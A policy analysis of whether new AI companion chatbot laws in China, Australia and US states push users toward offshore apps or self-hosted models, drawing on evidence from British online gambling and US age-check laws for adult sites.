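# Will strict rules on AI companions push users to offshore apps and self-hosted models?

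## Companion AI, the new laws, and where users can go instead

A companion AI is a chatbot that a company offers, or a person uses, for a continuing personal relationship, as a friend, partner or confidant. A roleplay AI is a chatbot that plays a character in a story or scene, often one that users wrote. The two overlap a good deal, because a year-long story between one person and one character is hard to tell from a relationship. Since late 2025, China, Australia and several US states have brought in rules for these services, mainly to protect children and people in distress. But the rules bind companies, and users can move to foreign apps or to models on their own computers, where the protections are missing. If enough users do, total harm could rise.

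### Who uses companions, and what happens to them

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) distinguishes specialised apps such as Replika, Chai, Nomi and Character.AI from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which people increasingly also use for company. The specialised apps remember personal details, express affection and maintain a consistent personality. Some send the first message, and some offer romantic or sexual interaction. Both groups run on large language models, the systems that generate the text. Companies create the persona by retraining the model and placing written instructions before the conversation, and a hobbyist running their own model can do much the same.

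Estimates of how many people use companions depend on what counts as one. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 and found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. It estimates that this 8% represents about 200,000 children. In China the big companies put custom personas inside their main assistants, so the pool of users was far larger. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* puts Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, at roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and its rival Qwen at about 166 million. Millions of them had formed relationships with personas on the two apps before both companies shut the feature in July. The article also cites a forecast that people aged 18 to 24 will make up about 65% of the Chinese companion market by 2027. Market forecasts are unreliable, but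 if this one is even roughly right, the typical user is a young adult, while most of the American rules aim at minors.

Users report benefits from companions, and lawmakers concede some of them. Fraser and colleagues find that people value companions' reliability, affirmation and lack of social risk, and that companions often complement human relationships rather than replace them. Just Security cites a JAMA study from June 2026 in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those users found the advice helpful. That figure reflects users' own opinions and doesn't show that their mental health improved. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), one of the new laws, opens with a finding that companions may offer "accessible emotional support" before describing the risks.

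Dependence is the hardest of those risks to measure. Just Security reports that in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over a fifth tended to rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and about as many would rather chat with AI alone than with other people. But the survey covered AI in general, so it can't show how much of this tendency comes from companions.

The evidence on sexual content and on suicidal users is firmer, because a regulator, eSafety, got it from the companies. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. None of the four had meaningful age checks. They relied mainly on users to state their own age, although many of these chatbots can produce sexually explicit material. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm in a conversation. Nomi and Chub AI employed no dedicated safety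 staff.

Several deaths made these gaps a political issue. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself after a sustained romantic exchange with a companion on Character.AI. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died after long use of ChatGPT during a period of acute distress. Fraser and colleagues treat such cases as sentinel events, which reveal a plausible mechanism but do not establish that companions cause suicide in general. They add that OpenAI's reported rate of 0.15%, applied to about 800 million users, comes to more than a million suicide-related conversations a week. That figure measures how often a chatbot has to respond well, not how often harm occurs.

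### The laws

Of the new laws, China's restricts services for adults the most. Five agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. The Measures cover services that simulate a person's character and sustain emotional interaction with the public in China, and they forbid designs that induce emotional dependence at any age. The fines are small, at most RMB 200,000 (about US$30,000), but the authorities can also order a service to stop. The Measures' territorial reach matters more for displacement. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the Measures do not mention foreign providers, whom China's earlier generative AI rules name expressly, and concludes that they probably do not extend to services run from abroad.

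In Australia, companies draft industry codes, which the regulator, eSafety, registers and enforces. According to CADE's *Australia expands age verification rules to AI chatbots*, eSafety registered the last six of its Age-Restricted Material Codes on 9 September 2025, and they took effect on 9 March 2026. A company that defies a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

California's governor signed SB 243, an early US law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025 (Digital Policy Alert). Other states followed with laws that differ mostly in which chatbots count as companions. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), California and Washington define a companion by what the chatbot is capable of, while Oregon's definition depends on behaviour and covers systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions on emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue.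 Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that California's definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The law they describe, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine. It keeps SB 243's definition but replaces its duties towards known minors with heavier ones.

New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) is broader still, covering any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", apart from narrow tools such as customer service bots. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Gluck told the Associated Press several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. The industry group Tech:NYC warned that the law could cut teenagers off from tutoring and coding tools, according to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). A broad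 definition affects displacement in opposite ways, because it gives more users a reason to leave but leaves fewer lawful, uncovered services nearby for them to go to.

| Law | In force | Services covered | Core duty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Disclose that the chatbot is AI where users might be misled; keep a suicide and self-harm protocol | Gluck; Digital Policy Alert |
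| Australia, Age-Restricted Material Codes | 9 March 2026 | Many online services, companion chatbots included | Keep age-inappropriate material from children; provide crisis information | eSafety; CADE |
| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Services that simulate a personality and sustain emotional interaction | Do not induce dependence; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | Just Security; Latham & Watkins |
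| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship | Disclose AI status to everyone; keep a crisis protocol; no manipulative engagement with minors | Washington State Legislature |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Systems designed to simulate a relationship, by the behavioural test | Disclose AI status where users might be misled; keep a crisis protocol that goes beyond a first referral | Gluck |
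| California SB 1119 | 1 January 2027; most duties from 1 July 2027 | As SB 243 | Determine each user's age or protect everyone as a minor; risk assessments and audits if children may use the service | Eichen and Leong |
| New York S9051B, signed 28 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Nearly all conversational generative AI | None of twelve "unsafe" features unless the operator has established that the user is an adult | New York State Senate; Levy |

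Four of the seven start on 1 January 2027, so no one has yet seen how American users respond to them.

Congress had enacted no AI companion law by mid-November 2026, despite many bills. Senators Curtis and Schiff unveiled the SAFE KIDS Act in June, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a comprehensive federal framework for chatbot providers. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that Senators Kim and Husted introduced a bill in July against romantic chatbot interactions with children. In August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals that deal partly with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with a House-passed package that several senators called "toothless".

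By November the senators hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the attached measure would widen victims' right to sue online platforms over child sexual exploitation, which is a separate issue from companion AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate Senate draft would override state AI laws. If Congress passed a version that covered companion chatbots, one national rule could replace the differing state laws, and users could no longer avoid a rule by appearing to be in another state.

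### The displacement hypothesis

Displacement occurs when a rule causes people to shift their use from a service that follows it to one that doesn't. The hypothesis that displacement defeats companion laws depends on four causal steps: the rule makes the service worse or harder to reach, users leave as a result, they continue elsewhere, and the alternative is more harmful. Each step can fail on its own.

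Users are unlikely to switch apps over a rule they hardly notice. Under SB 243, an adult who clearly knows the companion is software may never see a disclosure, and the crisis protocol appears only when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. Blocking users or removing features is more noticeable. Chub AI blocked all Australian users after eSafety's notices, and Character.AI removed open-ended chat for under-18s.

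Whether people then leave is harder to predict by reasoning alone, because attachment to a companion can either keep them on an app or lead them away from it. Someone with a year of shared history on one company's servers has a strong reason to complete an age check. But if the rule changes the companion's character, the same attachment is a reason to look for the old one elsewhere.

People who leave may stop using companion AI or switch to another service that also follows the rule, so not everyone who leaves is displaced. The shares multiply, so even modest losses at each step leave only a small share of users who move outside the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule noticeably worsens the service for half its users, a fifth of those leave, and half of the leavers move to a service outside the rule. Five in every hundred of the original users have then moved outside the rule.

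The last step in the argument should compare the app a user moves to with the app they used before the law, rather than with a companion app that obeys the new laws, beside which almost any unregulated app looks dangerous. eSafety's findings show how little protection some of the unreformed apps gave. Someone who moves from one app without crisis referral to another has missed an improvement but is otherwise where they started. Total harm rises only if the services people move to are worse than their old ones by enough to outweigh the gains among everyone who stayed.

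### Four outcomes and three destinations

Dale, a hypothetical user, is 34, lives in Buffalo, New York, and works nights. Most days for the past year, he has talked to Wren, a ship's navigator character he created on a large roleplay app. From 1 January 2027, the app's operator must establish that Dale is an adult before letting Wren profess feelings or bring up the insomnia he mentioned last week. The law exists to protect children. Dale is an adult, but he dislikes the idea of scanning his face for a chatbot company. If he does it anyway, he keeps Wren and the law has worked as its drafters intended. There are four other possible outcomes.

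The operator may do nothing, which is *noncompliance by the service*. Dale then keeps Wren, never sees an age check and has no reason to move. Anyone who judged the law by how few users leave the service would mistake this for a success.

Dale may turn to *circumvention*, which means evading the restriction while still using the restricted service. He could use a VPN (virtual private network), a tool that makes a user appear to be somewhere else, and choose a state where the app doesn't ask users their age. The New York law applies based on where the user physically is, so it still covers him, but the operator can't tell that he is in New York. The app's statistics would show one fewer user in New York and one more in the other state.

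A user of a restricted service may switch to another one (*substitution*) or delete the app and take up nothing similar (*cessation*). Cessation is not automatically good for a lonely user, who loses any benefits of the companion along with its risks.

If Dale substitutes another service, the easiest choice is a smaller domestic app. New York's definition of an operator has no minimum size, so the law covers a three-person company just as it covers the one he left, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A small company may comply, or it may break the rule and count on going unnoticed, which would make it a noncompliant service (one that a rule covers but that does not follow it). Just Security raises this possibility for China, where the largest platforms removed their personas almost overnight and smaller apps kept running.

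An offshore app is one run from a country whose authorities do not apply the user's home rules. New York's attorney general can proceed against violators "within or outside the state", so Dale's new app may be breaking the law from the moment he logs in, but enforcing an order against its owner would be harder. If Latham & Watkins have read the Measures correctly, a user in Shanghai who made the same switch would probably be on a service the Measures do not cover. Both users would lose their home protections, but the Chinese regulator would have no violation to pursue.

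The third destination is self-hosting, which means running the model on one's own computer or on a rented machine that one controls. Dale would download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can obtain and run, and paste in his description of Wren. He might choose an uncensored model, which someone has altered so that it rarely refuses a request. The American laws impose duties on an operator who provides a companion to a user or makes one available. On a plain reading, Dale would have no operator if he ran Wren for himself on his own machine, so nobody would have to check his age, point him to a crisis line or answer to the attorney general.

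## What online gambling shows about users leaving licensed sites

Gambling regulators have long had to ask where customers go when a rule makes a lawful service less attractive. A gambler who dislikes a deposit limit or an identity check can open an account with an unlicensed site, much as Dale can download another companion app. These departures should be easier to measure in gambling, because licensed operators report their revenue and many payments pass through banks. But the British regulator and the industry it licenses disagree about how many people leave and why.

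### Counting players and counting money

Channelisation is the share of a country's gambling that takes place with licensed operators. It can be a share of players or of money, and the two figures can differ widely. For example, if 950 of a country's 1,000 online gamblers use licensed sites and lose £20 a month each, they lose £19,000 together. If the other 50 use unlicensed sites and lose £400 a month each, they lose £20,000 together. Channelisation is then 95% by players but only 49% by money.

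People who use both kinds of site complicate the count. If 45 of the 50 also keep a licensed account that they rarely use, a regulator who counts everyone with a licensed account would report a licensed share of 99.5%.

The rate can also fall when nobody leaves. Suppose the country introduces a deposit limit, the 950 licensed players cut their combined losses from £19,000 to £10,000, and the other 50 gamble as before. Channelisation by money drops from 49% to 33%. A lobbyist could present that as a flight to the black market, although the only change is that licensed customers lost less, which was the purpose of the limit. A falling rate is evidence of displacement only if unlicensed gambling grew more than it would have without the rule.

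### The British dispute

The main figures in the dispute come from H2 Gambling Capital, a company that sells gambling market data. Its *UK Offshore Gambling Market Reaches Stakes of £16.6bn in 2025* (2026) reports that stakes with illegal operators rose from about £5bn in 2019 to £16.6bn in 2025, doubling in the last two of those years, while the licensed share fell from 97% to 92% over the whole period. The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, cites this research in its campaign over financial risk assessments, which are checks for signs that a customer's gambling is causing financial trouble. The Council argues that unless the checks are frictionless, they will drive customers to unregulated sites. According to the Gambling Commission's *Blog posts* page, the regulator's board decided in July 2026 to introduce the assessments anyway, in stages.

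Stakes make any gambling market look large because players bet their winnings again. Someone who deposits £20 may stake several hundred pounds before the money runs out. Yield, which is stakes minus winnings, is closer to what players lose. The Straight's *Report says UK illegal gambling market has surged since 2019* cites H2's estimate that offshore yield was £685m in 2025, up from about £200m six years earlier. That is around 4% of the stakes, though it has grown just as fast as they have.

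H2's May release does not explain how the company arrived at these numbers. It showed more of its working in *H2 Analysis of UK Online Tax Increase Leads to Onshore Channelisation Falling* (2025), a forecast of what would follow when Britain almost doubled its duty on online casino games in April 2026 and raised betting duty a year later. H2 starts with the yield that licensed operators report and projects it to 2027/28. It then assumes that the tax will cut licensed yield by 16% for casino games and 8% for sports betting, which removes about £1.1bn. Finally it assumes that 55% of the lost yield moves offshore, a share it takes from the Netherlands. Offshore yield then more than doubles, from £563m to £1,186m, and channelisation falls from 94% to 87%. (The 84% in H2's headline counts bonuses as well.)

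The forecast doubling therefore follows from the two assumptions, and H2 doesn't show how it got the £563m it starts from. On the same numbers, total gambling falls by £510m, or 5%, because the licensed market loses more than the offshore market gains. In November 2025 H2 put the licensed share at 94% by yield. Six months later it gave 92% for 2025, without saying whether it had revised the estimate or changed the measure.

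Another industry-funded estimate is far lower. The Betting and Gaming Council commissioned Frontier Economics' *Uncovering the scale of black market gambling in Great Britain*, which used a survey of over 6,000 people. Regulus (2024), in a report published by the gambling company Entain, gives Frontier's result as £2.7bn in online stakes, about 2.1% of the market, and calls it conservative. H2's series implies about £8.3bn for 2023, roughly three times as much.

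The Gambling Commission, which licenses operators in Great Britain, has declined to publish a figure for the size of the illegal market. It gave its reasons in the last of four reports that share the title *Illegal online gambling* (2025). Surveys are unreliable because people remember their gambling spending badly, and many don't know whether the site they used had a licence. A second method multiplies the time people spend on illegal sites by what gamblers lose per minute. But the Commission's main data on losses per minute come from licensed accounts in 2018–19, and slot machine losses had since fallen from about 32p to 24p a minute. It has no such figure for betting, the most common activity on illegal sites. A third method compares traffic to illegal and legal sites and applies the ratio to licensed operators' yield, which is the money they keep after paying out winnings. An error of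 half a percentage point in that ratio would change the estimate by £34.5m.

VPNs can also make the Commission's traffic estimates too low. The Commission buys the estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company that assigns a person's visits to the country where it first detects them that day. Someone in Britain who turns on a VPN only to gamble is therefore still counted as British, but someone who leaves it on all day is missing from the British figures. In a survey used in the Commission's report on traffic (2025), 26% of people who admitted using unlicensed sites (margin of error 19% to 34%) kept a VPN on all the time or used one specifically for gambling sites. If VPNs hide 19% of visits, the true total is 1.24 times the visible traffic, and if they hide 34%, it is 1.51 times. A French survey in 2023 found that 35% of illegal online gamblers used a VPN, which would give a multiplier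 of 1.54.

This error can grow just when a regulator most needs the data. Livesley (2026) reports for the Commission in *Illegal gambling* that VPN use jumped in July 2025, when new British online safety rules took effect, and later settled about 40% above its old level. If VPN use among illegal-site users rose in the same proportion, from 26% to about 36%, visits to those sites could grow by 16% with no increase in visible traffic.

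With those cautions, the traffic data do not show the surge that H2 describes. The Commission estimated 36 million visits to illegal sites in May 2024, 16 million that July, 36 million again that December and 20 million in July 2025. Livesley's update, which tests higher VPN use, finds no sustained growth up to February 2026. H2 and the Commission could both be right if most of the growth came before May 2024, or if people began to lose more per visit. But if the doubling came from more people gambling for longer, traffic should have risen at least somewhat.

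In November 2026 the Commission published its first survey baseline, which put the use of illegal sites at 1%, according to Halvorsen (2026) in *UKGC: 7.8 million illegal gambling URLs reported*. One critic, GCI, replied that the share of people using illegal sites doesn't measure how much money those sites take, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Gambling Commission Illegal Gambling Index Sets First Baseline*. The objection is sound, since 5% of players accounted for just over half the money in the imaginary country above, but it doesn't make any particular revenue estimate correct.

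| Estimate for Britain | What it measures | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2 Gambling Capital | Stakes with illegal operators, 2025 | £16.6bn | Not given |
| The Straight, quoting H2 | Offshore yield, 2025 | £685m | Not given |
| Regulus, quoting Frontier Economics | Online black-market stakes, published by 2024 | £2.7bn, about 2.1% of the market | Survey of over 6,000 people |
| Gambling Commission | Time on illegal sites, July 2025 | 152 million minutes (range 97 to 233 million) | Web traffic, adjusted for VPNs |
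| Halvorsen, on the Commission's baseline | Use of illegal sites, 2026 | 1% | Survey |

### Who uses unlicensed sites

The Commission's consumer research is more useful than any of the totals because it covers why people use unlicensed sites. For Phase 1 of *Illegal online gambling* (2025), Yonder Consulting surveyed 1,007 people in April 2024 who had gambled online in the previous four weeks, excluding those who had only played the lottery, bought scratch cards or bet privately. It then interviewed ten of them at length. Separately, it held focus groups with seven people who had gambled on unlicensed sites while registered with GAMSTOP, a free scheme that lets people bar themselves from every licensed gambling site in Great Britain.

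From the interviews and focus groups Yonder drew four types of user:

- *Self-excluders* have registered with GAMSTOP and look for sites outside it.
- *Skilled advocates* seek out unlicensed sites for better odds, unusual games or the chance to bet in cryptocurrency. They swap tips on Telegram and Reddit, and still do most of their gambling on licensed sites.
- *Social explorers* try new sites so that they can recommend them to friends, and rarely think about licences.
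- *Accidental tourists* arrive through a search result or an advertisement. Most had no idea that they had used an unlicensed site until the researchers pointed out the signs.

The samples were too small to show how common each type is. But no rule drove the accidental tourists or the social explorers away from licensed sites, so an estimate that treats all illegal gambling as business lost to regulation is too high. Some skilled advocates want products that British rules forbid, while others just want a better price.

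Phase 2 of *Illegal online gambling* (2025) surveyed 2,046 online gamblers in December 2024. Nine per cent said they had ever knowingly used an unlicensed site, and 2% had done so in the previous four weeks. The survey also asked about behaviour that suggests a site is illegal, such as signing up because it didn't check identity. People who reported such behaviour, together with those who had knowingly used an unlicensed site, made up a group of 668. In the previous four weeks, 74% of this group had spent more on licensed sites and only 4% had spent more on unlicensed ones. This is only limited evidence that people add illegal sites to legal ones instead of switching, because 52% of the group had used only licensed sites in that month. The result therefore partly describes people who had tried an illegal site once and gone back.

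Bank records avoid much of this problem because they don't depend on people's memory, and they support the same conclusion. In October 2026 the Commission published a study of people who had agreed to share their bank data. *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the study found 3,426 payments to illegal operators. *UKGC Study* (2026), an article on the same research, reports that 91% of those who paid illegal operators repeatedly also used licensed ones, and that 45% scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the level at which a person has suffered harm and may have lost control. People who agree to share their bank data may not be typical, however.

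Self-excluders matter most for harm because they have already recognised that they have a problem, and an unlicensed site removes the protection they chose. In Phase 1, 38% of respondents with a score of 8 or more had signed up to GAMSTOP at some point, and 51% had gambled on a site they knew or suspected was unlicensed. Both figures were 9% for the whole sample. One interviewee, whom the report calls Harriet, had two months of her exclusion left when she searched for sites she could use while on GAMSTOP and clicked the first results. The sites miscalculated her winnings, made withdrawals difficult and kept contacting her after she changed her phone number and email address. Counting users does not measure this harm, because Harriet counts the same as a retired football fan who once placed a small bet on an American game.

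Many illegal operators appeal to people who have excluded themselves from licensed sites by advertising as "not on Gamstop", a reference to Britain's self-exclusion scheme. *Gambling industry black market warnings about illegal gambling* (Newall and Jonsson, 2026) cites an estimate that such advertising makes up 84% of illegal gambling promotion in Britain. The Commission's published search data for August 2025 are consistent with this. Three variants of "casino not on Gamstop" together drew over 15,000 searches, while the most popular cryptocurrency term drew 1,220. Searches for sites without affordability checks were too rare or too new to register.

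Yonder surveyed only people who had gambled in the past four weeks, so it missed everyone who had stopped gambling with GAMSTOP's help. Its results therefore can't show that self-exclusion fails.

The same research gives some support to the industry's warning about new checks. Among the 82 people in Phase 1 who had never used an illegal site but might, 26% said that stricter demands for information, such as bank statements, could lead them to one. That is about 21 people, or 2% of the whole sample, and they were predicting their own behaviour. Phase 2 asked 117 recent users of illegal sites what had influenced their choice of site. Twelve per cent put the absence of identity checks among their top three reasons, compared with 7% who named avoiding GAMSTOP. *Gambling Commission: Access Friction Pushes Players To Illegal Sites* (2026) reports that Phase 3, published in October 2026, identified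 wariness of data checks as a key push factor, alongside the search for sites outside GAMSTOP. Checks probably push some customers off licensed sites, but none of these surveys shows how many leave or how much they spend afterwards.

### What happened when countries changed the rules

Measuring displacement properly requires tracking legal and illegal gambling before and after a particular rule. H2 considers the Netherlands the cleanest example. It estimates that in the year to August 2025, licensed Dutch revenue fell by €262m and offshore revenue rose by €150m. It attributes most of the licensed decline to new deposit limits, though taxes also rose. From these figures, H2 concludes that 57% of the lost revenue went offshore.

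That share is probably an upper limit, because it attributes all of the offshore growth to the Dutch changes, and an illegal market can grow for other reasons. If €50m of the increase would have happened anyway, the share that moved is 38%. The offshore figure is also H2's own estimate, so the Dutch example isn't independent evidence for the British forecast that H2 based on it. Even if the original share is correct, Dutch gamblers lost €112m less in total. Each euro lost offshore would have to do about 1.75 times as much harm as one lost on a licensed site to cancel out that reduction, which is possible if people like Harriet lose most of the offshore money.

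The data from Sweden and Denmark have the same weakness, although both countries license private operators and so should provide better tests. FocusGN's *Study suggests Nordic gambling regulators still in the dark* describes an academic review that found that most Nordic estimates, including official ones, draw heavily on H2. The reviewers concluded that even regulators don't fully know the assumptions behind these estimates. A rise or fall in Swedish channelisation after a tax change may therefore reflect a change in H2's model as much as a change in how Swedes gamble.

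An older American case points in the opposite direction. In 1971 New York legalised betting away from the racetrack, partly to compete with illegal bookmakers. Newall and Jonsson cite a policy paper's calculation that the illegal market had grown by 62% by 1974. According to the paper, it grew because convenient legal betting attracted people who would not otherwise have gambled, and some of them later moved on to illegal bookmakers.

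Newall and Jonsson use the case to question the industry's warnings, which depend on legal and illegal gambling being substitutes, so that less of one means more of the other. The two could instead be complements, meaning that people who gamble more legally also gamble more illegally. Restricting the legal market would then shrink the illegal one over time, because fewer people would develop the habit that leads them to it. They also object to a double standard. The industry has resisted advertising limits for years, arguing that no one has shown advertising causes harm, yet the research it funds on illegal gambling doesn't show causation either.

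Their own examples fail the same test. The New York figure, like H2's Dutch figure, compares one place before and after a change, with nothing to show what would have happened otherwise. Both authors also disclose interests. Newall advised a body attached to the Gambling Commission until 2025, and Jonsson works for a company that trains gambling operators in responsible gambling.

The industry's best reply comes from Regulus, which accepts that affordability checks, self-exclusion and limits on bonuses may all be desirable. It argues that each one makes licensed sites less convenient, and that the rules will backfire unless the state makes unlicensed sites less convenient too. That could be true whether the channelisation rate is 99% or 85%. The argument supports stronger enforcement at least as much as it supports weaker rules.

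Substitution and complementarity probably both occur, in different people. An occasional bettor who reaches a deposit limit may just bet less, while someone with a gambling problem may open an unlicensed account and keep the licensed one. The finding that 91% of repeat illegal customers also used licensed sites fits either explanation, because it doesn't show which type of site they used first. Newall and Jonsson suggest comparing American states as they legalise online gambling at different times, which would supply the missing control group.

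### Blocking sites and payments

If Regulus is right, much depends on whether regulators can make illegal sites harder to use. The report on disruption from the same series describes the Commission's usual sequence. In November 2024, the Commission found casinos that took payment in the currency of an online platform popular with children, and sent them notices to stop within 48 hours. When the casinos ignored the notices, the Commission went to registrars, which suspended the casinos' web addresses, and to search engines, which made them harder to find in Britain. Another site, which took bets in a video game's currency, blocked British visitors after a single notice.

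The Commission has greatly expanded this work. In the year to March 2024, its referrals led search engines to remove about 33,000 web addresses. Halvorsen reports that it referred 7.8 million in six months of 2026 and issued 1,005 notices to stop. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also grants stronger powers, though they were not yet in force when the law firm Harris Hagan described them.

These figures measure the regulator's actions and don't show whether anyone gambled less. In Phase 1, 17% of gamblers had tried to return to a site and found that it had been taken down, as had 63% of those with a severity score of 8 or more. Closures therefore seem to reach the people most at risk, although sites also disappear for other reasons. The survey didn't ask what people did after finding a site closed, but the Commission assumes that some of them register elsewhere. Its monthly count of illegal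 sites rose from 364 in May 2024 to 535 in July 2025, partly because it widened its search, while visits were lower at the end of the period than at the start. Operators may be replacing closed sites without winning new customers, which would be a modest success for the regulator.

The case for removing illegal sites from search results is clearer, because removal affects users while they are choosing where to gamble. Search engines were the most common route to illegal sites in Phase 1, at 35%, and Harriet's relapse began with a search. Removal helps less against Telegram groups, or against operators who already have a customer's phone number.

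Regulators and banks can also restrict payments. Licensed British operators cannot accept credit cards, and many banks let customers block gambling payments. Some self-excluders told Yonder that illegal sites appealed to them because they could pay by credit card or PayPal when they couldn't access other funds, so blocking those payments would make impulsive bets harder. Gamblers could still use cryptocurrency, which 9% of Phase 2 respondents had used to gamble at some point. In November 2026 the Commission said it would pursue illegal operators' payments and assets as well as their websites. It had referred over £40m in suspected criminal funds for freezing since January, according to *Gambling Commission Targets Illegal Operators' Funds* (2026).

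Experts disagree about how well crackdowns on unlicensed sites work. Newall and Jonsson recommend financial blocking to accompany stricter rules on the legal market. H2 says it has yet to see tangible evidence that crackdowns work in almost any market. Neither provides data on what customers did after a block.

### What carries over to companion AI

Gamblers add services more often than they swap them, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI companions. A user could keep the regulated app for everyday conversation and open an offshore one for whatever the first refuses to do. The regulated company would report no loss of users, and a lawmaker who relied on its figures would conclude that the rules had pushed almost no one offshore. Surveys would have to ask how people divide their time between apps, and VPN use would distort the traffic data as it does for gambling.

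Gambling also suggests that some users are more likely to leave than others. The companion users to worry about are those whom an app has cut off for their own protection, or who have tried to cut themselves off. They resemble Harriet, and a few of them could matter more than many people like Dale, who merely dislikes face scans. Companion apps share no self-exclusion register like GAMSTOP, so someone who locks themselves out of one app can still join another that follows the law.

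The comparison with gambling is weaker for free companion apps because they have no winnings to withhold. Fear of not being paid holds gamblers back on unlicensed sites, and several of Yonder's interviewees said they placed only small bets there for that reason. Companion users risk their privacy and may lose the character they have built, but those risks are less immediate, so offshore companions could take up a larger share of people's time than offshore casinos take of their betting. Hours spent with a companion are also a worse measure of harm than gambling losses, which are themselves imperfect, because an hour may comfort one person and isolate another.

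Licensing also makes illegal gambling sites easier for regulators to identify. The Commission searches for gambling sites and rules out every operator on its public register. The American laws on AI companions create no register of licensed companies. To learn whether an app complies, an official has to examine how it treats minors or responds to talk of suicide. Nobody can calculate a channelisation rate for companions until most of the market has been examined this way.

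Only some AI companions leave payment trails as online casinos do. Paid offshore companions need a way to collect subscriptions, so banks and card companies could put pressure on them as they can on casinos. Free apps and models run on a user's own computer may leave no trace in bank records. Gambling offers no precedent for self-hosting, because a gambler always needs someone else to take the bet.

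## What age checks on adult sites did to browsing

Pornography sites resemble companion apps more than casinos do. Most are free, and a visitor who dislikes an age check can open a rival site in seconds. American states also adopted age-check laws at different times, which gives researchers the comparison group that the gambling studies lacked.

### The American laws and how the sites responded

Louisiana's age-check law took effect on 1 January 2023, and 24 other states have since followed its model. According to *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026), these laws require a site to check that its visitors are adults if a substantial part of its content is pornographic. Most states set that threshold at a third. A site can ask for an identity document or a payment card, or use software that estimates age from a face. Sites that don't comply risk lawsuits and fines,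 which in Louisiana can reach $5,000 a day. The laws don't cover social media platforms, even those that carry a lot of pornography.

The largest sites reacted in opposite ways. Pornhub, whose parent company is Canadian, blocked all visitors, adults included, in 23 of the 25 states. It stayed open in Louisiana, where an outside company checks ages, and in Ohio, where it argues that the law doesn't apply to it. XVideos and XNXX, which belong to a Czech company, stayed open without checking ages and relied on state laws being hard to enforce against a foreign company.

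In most of these states, then, Pornhub didn't offer users an age check. The American evidence mainly shows how people respond to a block, like the one Chub AI imposed on Australians. It is weaker evidence of how they respond to a face scan they can choose to complete.

### Where the hours went

Brown and colleagues used browsing records from Comscore, an audience measurement company, for about 550,000 computers, phones and tablets between January 2022 and December 2024. The owners had agreed to install software that logs which sites they visit and for how long. Comscore gives each device a fixed home location, so a Texan's device still counts as being in Texas when it connects through a VPN.

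The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period, to separate the effect of the restrictions from other changes. Suppose weekly time on adult sites falls from 60 minutes to 40 in a state where Pornhub has blocked access, and from 60 to 55 in states where it hasn't. The five-minute fall in the second group must have some other cause, such as the season. Subtracting it from the 20-minute fall in the first state leaves 15 minutes attributed to the block.

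The states acted at different times, so a state that lost Pornhub in January is a poor comparison for one that lost it in June, because its residents have already changed their habits. Brown and colleagues therefore built a separate comparison for each of the 15 states where restrictions began by November 2024. Each one runs from 16 weeks before the restriction to eight weeks after it, and compares the state only with states where Pornhub remained open throughout. They then stacked the 15 comparisons to estimate one average effect.

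The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same path without the restriction. They nearly did in the weeks before it, when time on Pornhub differed between them by about 0.05 minutes a week, compared with a fall of 0.76 minutes afterwards.

The main results cover the 25 most popular adult sites, which took about three-quarters of all the time that people spent on such sites. The average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on them before the restrictions. (The figure is low because two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site.)

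| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Share of all earlier time | Share of earlier time on sites that restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | 49% | – |
| Stayed on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 | 30% | 59% |
| Moved to noncompliant sites | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |

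In round numbers, of every 100 hours people spent on adult sites before the restrictions, 50 were already on sites that never restricted anyone, 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to noncompliant sites and 10 ended.

The first 50 hours reflect the sites' decisions, since their users had no reason to change anything. A forecast for an AI companion law should likewise start with the share of use on services that are likely to comply, then estimate how many users will leave.

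On the sites that did restrict access, people kept nearly three times as many hours by using VPNs as they moved to noncompliant sites. Someone who reaches Pornhub through a VPN is on the same site as before, with whatever moderation it had. Only 10 hours moved to noncompliant sites and another 10 ended, so an hour on a noncompliant site would have to do twice as much harm as an hour on the original site to cancel the reduction in harm. Companion users probably have even more reason to choose a VPN, because it lets them keep a character and its memory, while video sites are largely interchangeable.

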